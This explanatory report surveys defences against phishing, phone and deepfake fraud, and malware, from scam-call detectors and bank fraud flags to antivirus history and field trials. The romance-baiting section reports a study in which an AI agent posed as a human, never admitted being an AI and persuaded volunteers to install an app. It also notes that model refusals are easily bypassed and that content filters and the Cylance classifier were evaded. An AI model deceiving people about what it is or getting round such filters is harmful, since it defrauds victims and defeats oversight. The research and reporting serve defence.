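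They conclude that the best defences are those that already work against human attackers, including email filters, browser warnings about malicious sites, operating-system security and user training. They also argue that defenders need powerful AI, so restricting capable models could leave defenders worse off than attackers who train or download their own. Rescorla likewise recommends focusing on the downstream effects of misuse.

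The evidence on phishing mostly supports this view, since refusals are easy to get around and attackers can use open models. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argues that the broader essay underestimates how much AI differs from earlier technologies. That criticism is mainly about other risks, and someone could accept it and still prefer to stop phishing at the inbox.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals can deter people with little skill or patience, and many would-be fraudsters may fit that description. The downstream defences they list also vary in quality. Litvak cites Rozema and Davis (2025), a controlled study of 12,511 employees in which neither lectures nor interactive training significantly reduced clicks on phishing emails.

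The claim that the model lacks context is also weaker for a hosted service than for a single request, because the operator can see a whole series of requests from one account. Thousands of invitations from different invented organisers would be hard to explain as marketing. Chen, Wu and colleagues find that such screening can reveal an intention that emerges only over several exchanges, and can stop an email before anyone sends it. Only three of the 18 defences they reviewed worked at that stage, so there may be room for improvement. Screening by the operator doesn't cover people who run an open model at home, but it could make bulk misuse of hosted models harder without refusing every request for a persuasive email.

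## Deception by phone, video and chat

If an attacker phones an accountant or contacts her on a workplace chat service, an email filter has nothing to examine. Another company may be able to check the call or chat, but it usually has less evidence than an email provider. On some services, nobody outside the conversation can read it.

### Who can check each channel

| Channel | Who can check the content | Main difficulty |
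|---|---|---|
| Email | The email provider and any filter the employer adds | Attackers can write from real accounts |
| Text message | The phone network or the recipient's phone | A short message contains little evidence |
| Phone call | Mainly the recipient's phone, since networks usually judge only the number | Someone or something has to listen |
| Workplace chat and calls | The company that runs the service | Outsiders can often contact staff directly |
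| Encrypted private messaging | Only the devices in the conversation | The operator cannot read the messages |

Services such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, so only the participants' devices can read a message. The operator therefore cannot run a language model over everyone's conversations, the way an email provider can. It can still notice when one account contacts thousands of strangers, and users can report messages to it.

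Text messages are easier to filter. Edaily's *AI Blocked 500 Million Malicious Texts and 12 Million Spam Calls* (2026) reports that an AI service Samsung developed with the Korea Internet & Security Agency, a government body, has blocked about 500 million malicious texts before they reached users. A phone maker can therefore filter texts on a large scale, but the count doesn't measure how many malicious texts got through or how many blocked texts were legitimate.

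A phone network normally has to decide whether to block a call before anyone speaks, so it relies on the number. That works badly when the number looks ordinary. *Why Can’t Telco Stop ‘010’ Voice Phishing Calls?* (Kim, 2026) describes criticism of South Korean networks for failing to block fraudulent calls from numbers starting with 010, the country's normal mobile prefix.

Networks can also block numbers that users report, but the reports are few and often lack detail. Choi (2026), in *1,300 Voice Spam Reports through SKT's A-dot*, reports that SK Telecom added a reporting function to its AI call app at the end of September 2026, and that the agency received about 1,300 reports through it in a month. The agency has difficulty analysing calls that people report through other routes without attaching a recording. By comparison, Microsoft (2026) reports that it screens an average of 5.2 billion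 emails a day.

### Malicious calls at work

Microsoft reports that at the end of June 2026, attackers were making nearly ten times as many malicious calls a week on Teams, its workplace chat and calling service, as in mid-2025. The weekly number had grown by about 80% since January. The number of phishing emails Microsoft detected fell from 2.7 billion in April to 2.4 billion in June.

These figures do not show that attackers were giving up email for Teams. The calls started from a low base, and Microsoft's next quarterly report shows that email phishing rose sharply again at the end of September. Better detection may also explain part of the growth in calls. In *From Impersonation Calls to Transparent Reporting*, Pinkston (2026) announced new tools in March for investigating Teams calls and acknowledged that security teams had lacked the coverage of calls that they had of email. Microsoft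 counts attempted calls, and a growing share of them go unanswered or end quickly.

Most of the attackers pose as the company's IT help desk and warn that the employee is about to lose access to an account. In a November 2025 case, Microsoft's incident-response team found that a fake support worker had failed with two employees before persuading a third to grant remote access to a computer. The attacker then steered the employee to a fake login page, which also downloaded malicious programs. Endpoint protection had nothing to detect until that last stage. An alert after the first failed call could have warned the third employee much earlier.

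### Cloned voices and faces

Attackers can impersonate the help desk without AI, because employees rarely know the voice of everyone in IT. Voice cloning matters more when the attacker poses as someone the victim knows.

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains that a voice-cloning system has two main neural networks. The first turns a sample of someone's speech into a numerical description of the voice. The second uses that description to produce new speech from typed text or by converting a recording of a different speaker. Live face-swapping software tracks the fraudster's expressions on camera and draws another person's face over the fraudster's own, frame by frame.

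The best-known case happened in early 2024 at the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup. An employee doubted an email about a secret transaction, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer. The attackers removed those doubts with a video call that showed faked versions of the officer and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, more than US$25 million. Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance from public videos, so they may not have needed live impersonation.

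In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that cost as little as $5 a month. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners without mentioning AI. The listeners judged a real voice and its clone to be the same person about 80% of the time. The typical listener made that judgement for only 11% of pairs from two different people with similar voices, so listeners were not simply treating every pair as a match.

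Another 300 listeners, who knew that some of the clips were AI-generated, correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. Listeners did better with longer clips, and the average clip lasted only about five seconds, so a whole phone call might give people a better chance. But a victim who has just heard that a relative is in prison is unlikely to concentrate on sound quality.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 people could tell AI voices from human ones, using the opening lines of scam calls to make the test more realistic. Participants were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing, and were often confident when they were wrong. But the test used just two AI voices and two human speakers, so the result may depend heavily on which voices were chosen. Training may not help much. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their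 detection* (2026) cites a large experiment in which people spotted 73% of fakes, and hearing examples beforehand improved this only slightly.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, also found that clones can sound as real as human voices. Like Barrington and colleagues, they used strangers' voices. People may be better at detecting a clone of a voice they know, such as their daughter's or manager's, and familiar voices matter most for impersonation.

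### Tools that check a call

Scam detectors on phones usually turn the conversation into text first. A model then looks for signs of fraud, such as a caller who claims to be from the bank and tells the customer to move money to a "safe" account. If the risk seems high, the phone warns its owner. In November 2026, the South Korean phone company KT launched a detector that also analyses the caller's tone and speaking speed (Cha, 2026, *KT Uses AI to Catch Voice Phishing*).

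A correct warning is useless if it comes after the victim has read out a login code. The detector in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) made useful predictions before calls ended, but the researchers did not measure how quickly it reacted after the caller said something fraudulent. Their main test also used scripted conversations and synthetic speech, without the interruptions and background noise of real calls. Waiting for more of the conversation gives a model more evidence but leaves less time to act, a trade-off that *One Size Fits All?* (2025) describes in earlier research. That research also found that language models missed many scams.

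Safety rules built into general-purpose models can also hinder scam detection. In *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026), models performed better on transcripts of 100 calls than on the recordings, mainly because content filters blocked recordings that contained swearing, threats or callers posing as police, all of which are common in real scams.

Accuracy figures from real phone calls are scarce. Because few calls are fraudulent, a detector must have a low false-alarm rate. Suppose someone receives 2,000 calls a year, two of them fraudulent. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would give about 20 false warnings and at most two correct ones.

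Call screening avoids some of this problem by leaving the decision to the phone's owner. Some Google and Apple phones can answer an unknown caller automatically, ask for a name and a reason for calling, and show the reply as text. This should discourage callers who depend on reaching thousands of people quickly. It is weaker against a fraudster who has a believable story or fakes a number from the victim's contacts. The British phone company O2 has taken a more aggressive approach. Lavan and colleagues mention its AI voice, Daisy, which keeps scammers talking to waste their time.

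A synthetic media detector estimates whether software generated a sound or picture. Barrington and colleagues point out that most such techniques examine recordings afterwards, and that detection during a live call is still difficult. A phone line also removes much of the fine detail in a voice, and attackers can switch to a newer voice generator that the detector was not trained on. Developers of voice software could add a hidden watermark to its output, but an attacker can choose software that doesn't add one.

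Even a perfect detector of synthetic voices would not reliably identify fraud, because most phone fraudsters can use their own voices and some honest callers use synthetic ones, including people who have lost the ability to speak. A synthetic voice is strong evidence of fraud only when the caller claims to be a particular person who would normally speak for themselves.

Warnings in workplace chat depend more on who is calling. Teams now shows a banner before and during a call that appears to impersonate a known organisation, and users can report a warning as mistaken. Pinkston gives no detection or false-alarm rate. Attackers have already made display names a less useful clue. In June, 52% of phishing attacks on Teams used generic display names, up from 42% in April, while obvious IT-support names became less common.

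### What banks catch

Much better field data exist for a later step, when the victim tries to send money. The Korea Times' *Voice phishing cases detected by major banks double in 2025* (2026) gives figures for the fraud-detection systems of five large South Korean banks. These systems monitor transactions and account activity, and do not listen to the call. The last two rows follow from the others:

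| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions flagged as suspected voice phishing | 796,000 | 1.11 million |
| Transactions the banks acted on | 125,000 | 157,000 |
| Cases confirmed as fraud | 4,343 | 8,760 |
| Confirmed share of flagged transactions | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Confirmed share of those acted on | 3.5% | 5.6% |

The systems improved, or fraud became more common, or both. In 2025 the banks still took temporary action against about 18 transactions for each fraud they confirmed. Some of the other 17 may also have been frauds, since a bank can confirm a fraud only if it learns what happened. The figures leave out frauds that the systems missed, so they cannot be used to calculate a detection rate.

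A bank can accept this many doubtful flags because a suspended payment can go through later. A phone that interrupted 17 calls to stop one fraud would annoy its owner far more, and most people would probably turn the feature off.

### Frauds that take weeks

Some frauds contain almost nothing suspicious until near the end. In romance-baiting, a stranger builds a friendship or romance over weeks or months, then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. For their study of romance-baiting, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of trafficking.

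The scam has three stages. Low-level workers first contact large numbers of people, often with a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical. They move the promising targets to an encrypted app, partly to avoid the checks on social media platforms. They then chat with each target every day and only gradually mention their own investment success. Once the target trusts them, a senior fraudster takes over and asks for money. The fake investment site shows large profits and often allows a few small withdrawals, which makes later, larger payments seem safe.

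In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, mostly by text. Language models are well suited to this work. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish messages and draft replies. Most operations also used face-swapping on short video calls to support their false identities. None of the insiders described a fully automated scam, and some said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model.

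Gressel and colleagues tested what automation could do by having 22 volunteers chat with two partners on WhatsApp for a week. The volunteers believed that both were people, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 did so for the AI and four for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more, and several praised it as a good listener.

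The comparison was not quite even, because the human partners were university staff with six hours of training and far less experience than professional scammers, and the two partners recommended different apps. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than investing one's savings. Still, the experiment shows that a model from early 2025 could keep up a convincing friendship for a week. Asking the partner whether it was an AI would not have exposed it. The researchers instructed three leading models to pose as human and asked them questions such as "Are you an AI?", and none of the answers in any trial revealed that they came from an AI.

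The researchers then ran three widely used content filters on 250 AI-generated conversations of each type. They counted a conversation as flagged if any single message triggered the filter:

| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
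| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The few romance-baiting flags were accidental. For example, OpenAI's filter classified a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. The paper therefore puts the true detection rate at zero.

That result is weaker evidence against AI-based defence than it seems. OpenAI's and Google's filters look for abusive language, not fraud, and all three tools judged one message at a time. The conversations also stopped before the request for money. A language model that read the whole exchange, including the investment pitch, would have much more evidence to judge. Gressel and colleagues recommend this approach, with the model looking for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of finance.

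It is hard to find someone who can run such a check. The dating site has the first few messages, the encrypted app's operator cannot read the rest, and the bank has only the payments. A victim who has already sent several small sums to the same recipient, and received some money back, may look to the bank like an ordinary investor. Often, only the victim's own phone holds most of the evidence.

### Privacy and false warnings

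Software on a phone can check conversations without breaking encryption, because the phone has to decrypt each message to display it. The messages stay private if the software only warns the owner, but not if it sends suspicious conversations to a company or the police.

Developers also want real calls to train better detectors. LG Uplus, another South Korean phone company, used to train its AI only on transcripts of calls. Park (2026), in *LG Uplus's ixi-O to Collect Original Call Audio*, reports that in August 2026 the company began also using the original recordings of users who consent, partly to improve its detection of voice phishing. A recording reveals much more than a transcript, including the speaker's voice, which a fraudster could clone. It also contains the voice of the person at the other end, who may not know that it is being collected. Some countries allow recording only if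 everyone on the call agrees.

*One Size Fits All?* proposes removing private details from a conversation before a language model checks it, with settings that users can adjust. This would work well for a home address or a medical condition, but it is harder with bank names and requests for account numbers, because these are both private and useful evidence of fraud.

False alarms matter most when the call is a real emergency. Suppose a teenager crashes a car, borrows a stranger's phone and rings home in tears to ask for money for a tow truck. The number is unknown, the caller is distressed and the request is urgent, just as in a "distress" scam. A false alarm that prompts the family to ask a question only the teenager could answer delays them by a few seconds, but one that blocks the call may leave the teenager at the roadside without help.

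## How endpoint protection detects malicious software, and how well

Antivirus software has to separate harmful programs from useful ones, ideally before they run. Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can always do this correctly. Companies still built detectors, attackers found ways around them, and most later detection techniques began as responses to particular evasions.

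### Cohen's proof

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The proof assumes that a perfect detector exists and shows that this leads to a contradiction:

1. Suppose someone has written a detector, D, that can examine any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus.
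2. An attacker can then include D in a new program, CV, which starts by running D on CV itself.
3. If D's answer is "virus", CV stops without infecting anything. CV is therefore not a virus, and the answer was wrong.
4. If D's answer is "not a virus", CV infects another program. CV is therefore a virus, and the answer was wrong again.

D makes a mistake either way, so a detector that is always right cannot exist.

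Monitoring programs' behaviour does not avoid the problem. Cohen gives the example of a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's text into software a computer can run. A compiler that produces a new version of itself counts as a virus under the definition, although programmers have good reasons to make compilers do this. Whether the compiler does harm depends on the text it receives, so detecting the harm would require recognising harmful text, which is the original problem.

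The proof rules out only a detector that gives a definite answer about every possible program and never errs in either direction. A real product can be useful despite some errors. It could, for example, flag every program that runs a virus detector on itself. CV would then do nothing, so the flag would be a false alarm, but about a program that nobody needs. Cohen suggested a similar compromise, in which users accept some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch many others. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) replaces the question with a weaker one about the risk of a security hazard, which a program can answer for a large class of behaviours.

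Cohen also pointed out that someone can always write a detector for one particular virus. The paper's example virus puts the line "1234567" at the start of each file it infects, so a computer could refuse to run any file that begins with that line. An attacker who knew about the check could change the line to "123456". Cohen expected attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, with an unclear result. The only protection Cohen could prove safe was to isolate users from one another, which would also stop them from sharing useful programs.

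### Signatures and viruses that change

Signature detection recognises copies of a known malicious file by a sequence of bytes that appears in that file and almost nowhere else. An analyst chooses the sequence, called a signature, and the antivirus software searches for it. This is fast and causes few false alarms, but it does not help the first victims, because somebody has to catch and analyse a copy of the file first.

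Virus writers responded by making every copy different. Cohen had already described an "evolutionary" virus that inserts random, harmless statements between its working ones each time it copies itself. He proved in the same paper that no program can always tell whether two programs are equivalent versions of one virus. By the early 1990s, real viruses were encrypting themselves with a new key for each copy. Some also varied the short decryption routine at the start, which was the only part a signature could still match.

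Antivirus software uses emulation to detect encrypted viruses, which have to decrypt themselves before they can do anything. It runs the beginning of a suspicious file in a simulated computer, waits for the file to decrypt itself, then searches the result for known signatures. Attackers added long delays to outlast the simulation, because a scanner can spend only a short time on each file. They also wrote viruses that rearranged their own instructions, so that decryption revealed no fixed pattern.

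Heuristics, which are rules about suspicious features, can catch a virus that no analyst has seen. A scanner might give a program points for modifying other programs or hiding its contents, and flag it if the total exceeds a threshold. But useful programs do these things too. Cohen describes a program that asks permission to compress other programs and attaches itself to each one so that it can unpack them later. It could save more than half of the disk space they take up, but it meets the definition of a virus. An attacker who knows the threshold can also stay below it, as Cohen had foreseen.

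### Neural networks, reputation and learned classifiers

Antivirus products used machine learning long before language models existed. In the mid-1990s, IBM researchers trained a neural network to recognise boot-sector viruses, which hide in the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. These viruses made up only about 5% of known viruses but caused nearly 90% of incidents. The network detected them from short byte sequences that were common in infected boot sectors and rare in clean ones. IBM distributed it to millions of users as part of its antivirus software.

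IBM's problem was unusually manageable because legitimate boot sectors varied much less than ordinary programs. A boot sector on a PC disk was only 512 bytes long and had one main function. Attackers soon began writing viruses for Microsoft Word documents instead, which a network trained on boot sectors could not detect.

Later, attackers automated the production of new variants, and the signature lists stored on each computer could not keep up. Antivirus companies began to keep more of the information on their own servers. *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013) describes how products increasingly looked up files in online databases that received continuous reports from millions of installations.

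These reports give each file a reputation. A program that has run on ten million computers for two years is probably safe, while one that appeared an hour ago on three computers deserves more suspicion. An attacker who makes a new file for every victim avoids signatures, but each file then has no history. A new accounting program from a small developer has no history either, so a strict reputation check will block some legitimate software. Attackers can also exploit a software company's good reputation, for example by stealing the digital certificate it uses to sign its programs.

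Developers train machine-learning file classifiers on millions of malicious and legitimate programs, using features such as each file's structure, the text inside it and the system functions it calls. A classifier then assesses a new file by its resemblance to those programs. It can do this before the file runs, even without an internet connection. Cylance, an American company, became one of the best-known sellers of this approach in the 2010s.

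In July 2019 two researchers at the Australian security company Skylight Cyber showed how to get past Cylance's classifier. They found that it was much more likely to rate files as safe if they resembled a particular video game, apparently because of an exception intended to prevent false alarms. They added text from the game to the end of malicious files, which still ran as before. This worked for all ten widespread malicious programs in one set and for more than 80% of the 384 in a larger set.

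Cylance, by then owned by BlackBerry, issued a fix and replied that this was not a universal bypass because it affected only one of the product's protective components. The researchers tested the classifier, so their success rate does not show how many of the files would have done damage on a fully protected computer. Still, the method left the malicious code intact and changed only what the model measured, much as an attacker can reword a phishing email to pass a filter.

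### Watching what programs do

Some intruders use only legitimate tools that are already on the computer, such as those administrators use to run commands, so a file scanner finds no malicious program. Endpoint detection and response deals with this by recording which program started which, what files each one changed and where it connected.

Suppose an employee opens a Word document labelled as an invoice. Word starts a command tool, which downloads a program that begins to encrypt hundreds of files. Each event might be innocent on its own, but the sequence is almost certainly malicious. Endpoint protection can stop the program, cut the computer off from the network except for a connection to the security team, and in some cases restore the changed files from saved copies.

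Cohen anticipated several parts of this in a 1984 paper. None of the systems examined for the paper recorded who owned a program that other users ran, and Cohen thought this kind of record was essential for detecting the simplest virus attacks. Cohen also suggested isolating a few users and cleaning their files while everyone else keeps working, because a cleaned program can otherwise be reinfected. One crude way to undo an infection was to delete every file written after a certain date, which would also remove a lot of legitimate work.

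Behavioural records are much bigger than lists of files and contain few attacks, so false alerts can easily outnumber real ones, as in Axelsson's example. Large companies employ people to investigate the alerts or pay another firm to do it. A household usually has nobody to investigate them, so products for home users have to act automatically, and only when the evidence is strong.

In May 2014 Brian Dye, a senior vice-president at Symantec, told the *Wall Street Journal* that antivirus was "dead" and estimated that it caught only about 45% of attacks. His remark, which people often quote as proof that antivirus had failed, reflected the move towards detection and response. Symantec was preparing to sell services for finding and containing intruders, so it had a reason to play down the older product, which still brought in a large part of its revenue. Dye did not say how he had arrived at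 the 45% figure. In field studies from the same period, antivirus performed better, at least against the malicious software that ordinary users encounter.

### A trial on 50 laptops

Laboratories usually test a product against files and web addresses they have selected, so the tests leave out the user. This matters because, as Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues note, most infections by 2013 needed someone to open an attachment, visit a website or install a program. The worms of the early 2000s had spread through open network connections with almost no human help.

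The researchers modelled their study on a medical trial to see how well antivirus works in everyday use. Between October 2011 and April 2012, they followed 50 people recruited on a Montreal university campus. Each bought an identical Windows 7 laptop at a reduced price and used it as their own for four months. All the laptops ran the same Trend Micro antivirus product. Participants brought their laptops in every month, and the researchers used other tools to look for anything the product had missed. Those who attended every session got back the cost of the laptop.

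The product detected 95 separate threats on 19 of the 50 laptops. Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues (2018), in *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks*, analysed the same trial more fully and counted 20 missed threats on ten laptops. Twelve were unwanted programs, seven were adware, which shows advertisements or redirects searches, and one was a fake antivirus program. The detection rate was therefore:

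95 ÷ (95 + 20) = 83%

If the 12 unwanted programs do not count as malware, the rate rises to 92%. Two laboratories had scored Trend Micro's product at 98% and 99% in the same period. At 98%, the product would have missed two or three of the 115 threats instead of 20.

Part of this difference depends on what counts as a threat. The researchers captured 19 of the 20 missed files and scanned them again with the same product several months after the trial, and it still detected none of them. Trend Micro may not have classified the browser toolbars among them as malicious. The researchers' own tools could also have missed some threats, which would make 83% too high. One participant accounted for 28 of the 95 detections, and without those the rate would be 77%. Trend Micro helped to fund the project, though the result was lower than the laboratory scores.

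The trial cannot show how many infections the product prevented, because every participant had it. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues inferred in 2013 that almost one in two new computers would become infected within four months without antivirus software. The estimate in the 2018 analysis was one in three. Both estimates are based on the 38% of laptops that had a detection, and assume that every detected file would otherwise have caused an infection.

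Participants with high computer expertise were more likely to encounter a threat. Seven of the nine did, compared with 16 of the other 41. The experts may have downloaded more software or taken more risks, but a group of nine is too small to say much more. Users also did not reliably notice threats that the product missed. In the reports about missed threats, eight users had noticed something strange on their computer and seven had not.

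The fake antivirus program was the only missed threat that a participant reported. The attacker used it for an ordinary social-engineering fraud. It displayed warnings about infections, shut down other programs and asked for payment details to fix the problem. The request for payment made the participant suspicious before the security product detected the program.

### Infection rates with and without protection

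Microsoft compared protected and unprotected computers on a much larger scale. Its Malicious Software Removal Tool arrives with Windows updates every month and removes certain widespread malicious programs. If the owner has agreed to share data, the tool also reports whether antivirus software is running and up to date. In the second half of 2012, about 24% of the computers were unprotected, meaning they had no up-to-date antivirus software running.

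Lalonde Lévesque, Somayaji and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring the health of antivirus ecosystems*, later used data from the same tool to study 126 countries. A smaller gap had appeared in an earlier report by the security company SurfRight, which covered 107,435 people who scanned their computers with its product in late 2009. The results differ widely:

| Data | Infected, protected | Infected, unprotected | Ratio |
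|---|---|---|---|
| SurfRight, over 55 days in 2009 | 32% | 46% | 1.4 |
| Microsoft, monthly in late 2012 | 0.14% to 0.38% | 1.16% to 1.36% | 5.5 |
| Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues, over four months in 2014 | 1.33% | 21.43% | 16 |

SurfRight's figures probably understate how well antivirus software worked. Many people run an extra scan because they already suspect an infection, so the protected group would have included unusually many people whose protection had failed.

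Microsoft's comparison, by contrast, probably overstates the benefit of protection. Some malicious programs disable antivirus software, and the computer then counts as both infected and unprotected, even if it was protected when the attack began. People who go without protection may also take more risks. On Windows 8, the first version of Windows with full antivirus protection switched on by default, unprotected computers were 16.2 times as likely to be infected as protected ones. Microsoft suggests that many of their owners had deliberately turned the protection off, some to run tools for pirating software. The removal tool also looks only for widespread malicious programs, which antivirus companies are likely to know, so its data are of little use for judging protection against a program made for a single victim.

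Comparing up-to-date with expired antivirus software avoids some of these difficulties, because owners of expired software had at least started out with protection. SC Magazine's *Microsoft report explores dangers of running expired security software* gives infection rates for home computers running Windows 8 and 8.1 of 0.6% with up-to-date protection, 2.2% with expired protection and 2.4% with none. Computers with expired protection were therefore infected almost as often as those with none, and nearly four times as often as those with up-to-date protection.

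The 2014 data for 126 countries point to a similar effect. The average infection rate was 2.02% among all users with an antivirus product installed, whether or not it worked. About 85% of these users had working, updated protection throughout, and their infection rate was 1.33%. The rest must have had a rate of roughly 6%, a little over four times as high. Most of the much larger gap in the table therefore comes from computers with no antivirus software at all, whose owners probably differed in other ways too.

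If the updates explain most of the fourfold difference, up-to-date antivirus software prevented about three-quarters of infections with widespread malicious programs. The true figure may be lower, because people who forget to renew their antivirus subscription may also forget to update their browser.

Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues found that 11% to 12% of people with an antivirus product lacked working, updated protection in any given month, and 40% had a change in their protection status during the four months. Making protection the default helped more than reminders had. According to Microsoft, 7% to 8% of Windows 8 computers were unprotected in late 2012, compared with about 30% of those running the original release of Windows 7. Some of the difference arose because Windows 8 was new, so fewer subscriptions had expired.

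The benefit also depended on the kind of attack. In Pakistan, unprotected computers were 11.7 times as likely to be infected as protected ones, but in South Korea they were only 1.6 times as likely. Microsoft attributes the small Korean gap to two families of malicious software that affected both groups about equally. One of them, Onescan, was a fake security product. Such products rely on persuading people to install them, which may be why real security software made so little difference.

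### Laboratory tests in 2026

Recent tests suggest that leading products still block most of the malicious software they face. *Real-World Threats Demand Real Results* (2026), by the Austrian testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, covers 20 products for home users, tested between February and May. The testers exposed each product to threats from the internet and checked whether the threats could alter the computer. They lowered a product's award if it raised too many false alarms. Seven products earned the top award, including Microsoft Defender, which comes free with Windows.

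AV-Comparatives also tests products for businesses. Its *Business Test Factsheet March-April 2026* (2026) describes one test with 200 malicious web addresses and another with 1,000 recent malicious files. To gain approval, a product had to score at least 90% in both tests and raise no false alarms on common business software. J-Stories' *Independent testing shows which business security products actually hold up* reports that 15 of 16 products qualified. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 products passed a separate test of endpoint prevention and response.

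A pass mark of 90% is not very demanding, because a product could miss 100 of the 1,000 files and still win approval, and an intruder may need only one. Small samples also make the best scores less certain. By the rule of three, a product that blocked all 200 malicious addresses could still have a true failure rate of up to 1.5%. The Montreal trial also suggests that detection is lower in daily use, though it tested only one product, almost 15 years ago.

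Testers can also include only the threats they know about. Earlier in 2026, AV-Comparatives found a worm inside files for Autodesk Maya, a 3D graphics program, on an online marketplace run by the games company Epic. Artists had little reason to distrust the site or to suspect that a 3D model could carry malware.

### Testing malware before release

Malware authors can test their own programs against antivirus products. A legitimate service such as VirusTotal scans a file with dozens of these products and shares it with the security industry, so an attacker who uploads a new program helps companies learn to detect it. Criminal services offered the same scan but promised to keep the files secret. An author could upload a program, see which products detected it, then disguise it and try again until none did.

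Scan4You was one of the largest of these services and ran from at least 2009 until 2016. A federal jury in Virginia convicted one of its operators, Ruslans Bondars, in 2018, and the court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. According to the US Justice Department, one customer used Scan4You to test a program that attackers later used to steal about 40 million payment-card numbers from shops in the United States. The theft cost one retailer about $292 million.

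The trade continued after Scan4You closed. In May 2025 Dutch police, working with the United States and Finland, took down AVCheck, which they described as one of the largest such services in the world. The authorities also seized websites that sold "crypting", a way of disguising a malicious file so that scanners no longer recognise it. A customer could disguise a file with a crypting service and then use AVCheck to test whether scanners still detected it.

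A product's detection rate in a laboratory is a poor guide to whether it will catch a file prepared in this way, because the author releases the file only after it has passed. This advantage is temporary, because once the file reaches many computers, an antivirus company can obtain a copy and send an update to all its customers. These services also mainly scanned files without running them on a working computer, so a clean result did not guarantee that a program would escape behavioural detection. A new file that passed the scan also still lacked the history of a well-known one.

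### When the protection is switched off or breaks

An intruder who cannot hide from a security product may try to disable it. Microsoft warned in its 2012 data that several common families of malicious software could switch off some security products without the user noticing. More recent ransomware groups often install a legitimate company's old device driver that has a known flaw. A driver can run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the flaw lets the intruder shut down security software from there. If a computer that normally reports every few seconds suddenly stops reporting, that is a useful warning, but only if someone is watching for it.

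Security products often run in the kernel, which makes them harder to disable but makes their errors more dangerous. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, which many large organisations use for endpoint detection and response. The update required the program to check a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20. Trying to read the missing value, the program read memory outside the list, and Windows crashed.

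CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of those in use. The effects were disproportionately large because Falcon's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals. Many computers could not start normally, so staff had to go to each one and delete the faulty file. CrowdStrike's investigation found that an error in its checking software had let the file through, and that earlier tests had never used the 21st input in a way that would have exposed the fault.

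Relying on one product can also help attackers, who then have only one detector to evade. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues found limited evidence of this in their 2014 data. Countries where a single antivirus company had a larger share of users tended to have higher infection rates once the researchers adjusted for other factors. Without that adjustment, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance, so the result may depend on how they built their statistical model.

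CrowdStrike promised to release such updates in stages and to give customers more control over when they received them. If the July update had gone first to 1% of the affected computers, it would have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. But releasing updates in stages also delays protection against new attacks for everyone in the later stages.

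## Protections that do not depend on recognising the attack

Mass virus outbreaks became rarer while antivirus software was improving, but in the same years software makers were closing the routes by which malicious programs reached computers. A computer that blocks unexpected connections is safe from a worm that needs one, even if its antivirus software does not recognise the worm. Similar protections exist against phishing, including passkeys, checks on the sender's domain and rules about payments.

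### How software makers closed the routes for viruses

The Blaster worm of August 2003 spread over the internet without any action by computer owners. It used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, but many owners had not installed the fix, and the firewall in Windows XP, which could have blocked the worm, was off by default. Microsoft later counted at least eight million infected computers. Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004, turned the firewall on and prompted owners to switch on automatic updates.

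Outbreaks like Blaster became less common afterwards, but it is hard to say how much the service pack contributed. More homes were getting routers, which also block unexpected connections, and many virus writers were turning from vandalism to theft, which works better when nobody notices the infection. Worms still spread despite the new defaults. Conficker infected millions of computers from late 2008, partly through a flaw Microsoft had just fixed and partly through USB sticks and weak passwords.

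The effect of removing AutoRun is easier to measure. This Windows feature could start a program as soon as someone plugged in a USB stick. In February 2011 Microsoft released an update that stopped this on Windows XP and Vista. By May, Microsoft's removal tool was finding fewer infections by malicious programs that used AutoRun, with the rate per scanned computer down 59% from 2010 on XP and 74% on Vista. Antivirus software is unlikely to have improved that much in three months, so the update probably caused most of the fall.

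Office macros, small programs inside documents, were another common route. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking them by default in files from the internet. Proofpoint counted about 66% fewer campaigns with macro attachments in June 2022 than in October 2021. Much of that fall came before most users had the new default, so attackers seem to have reacted to Microsoft's announcements. Many switched to other file types, and campaigns using disk images, compressed archives and Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175% over the same period.

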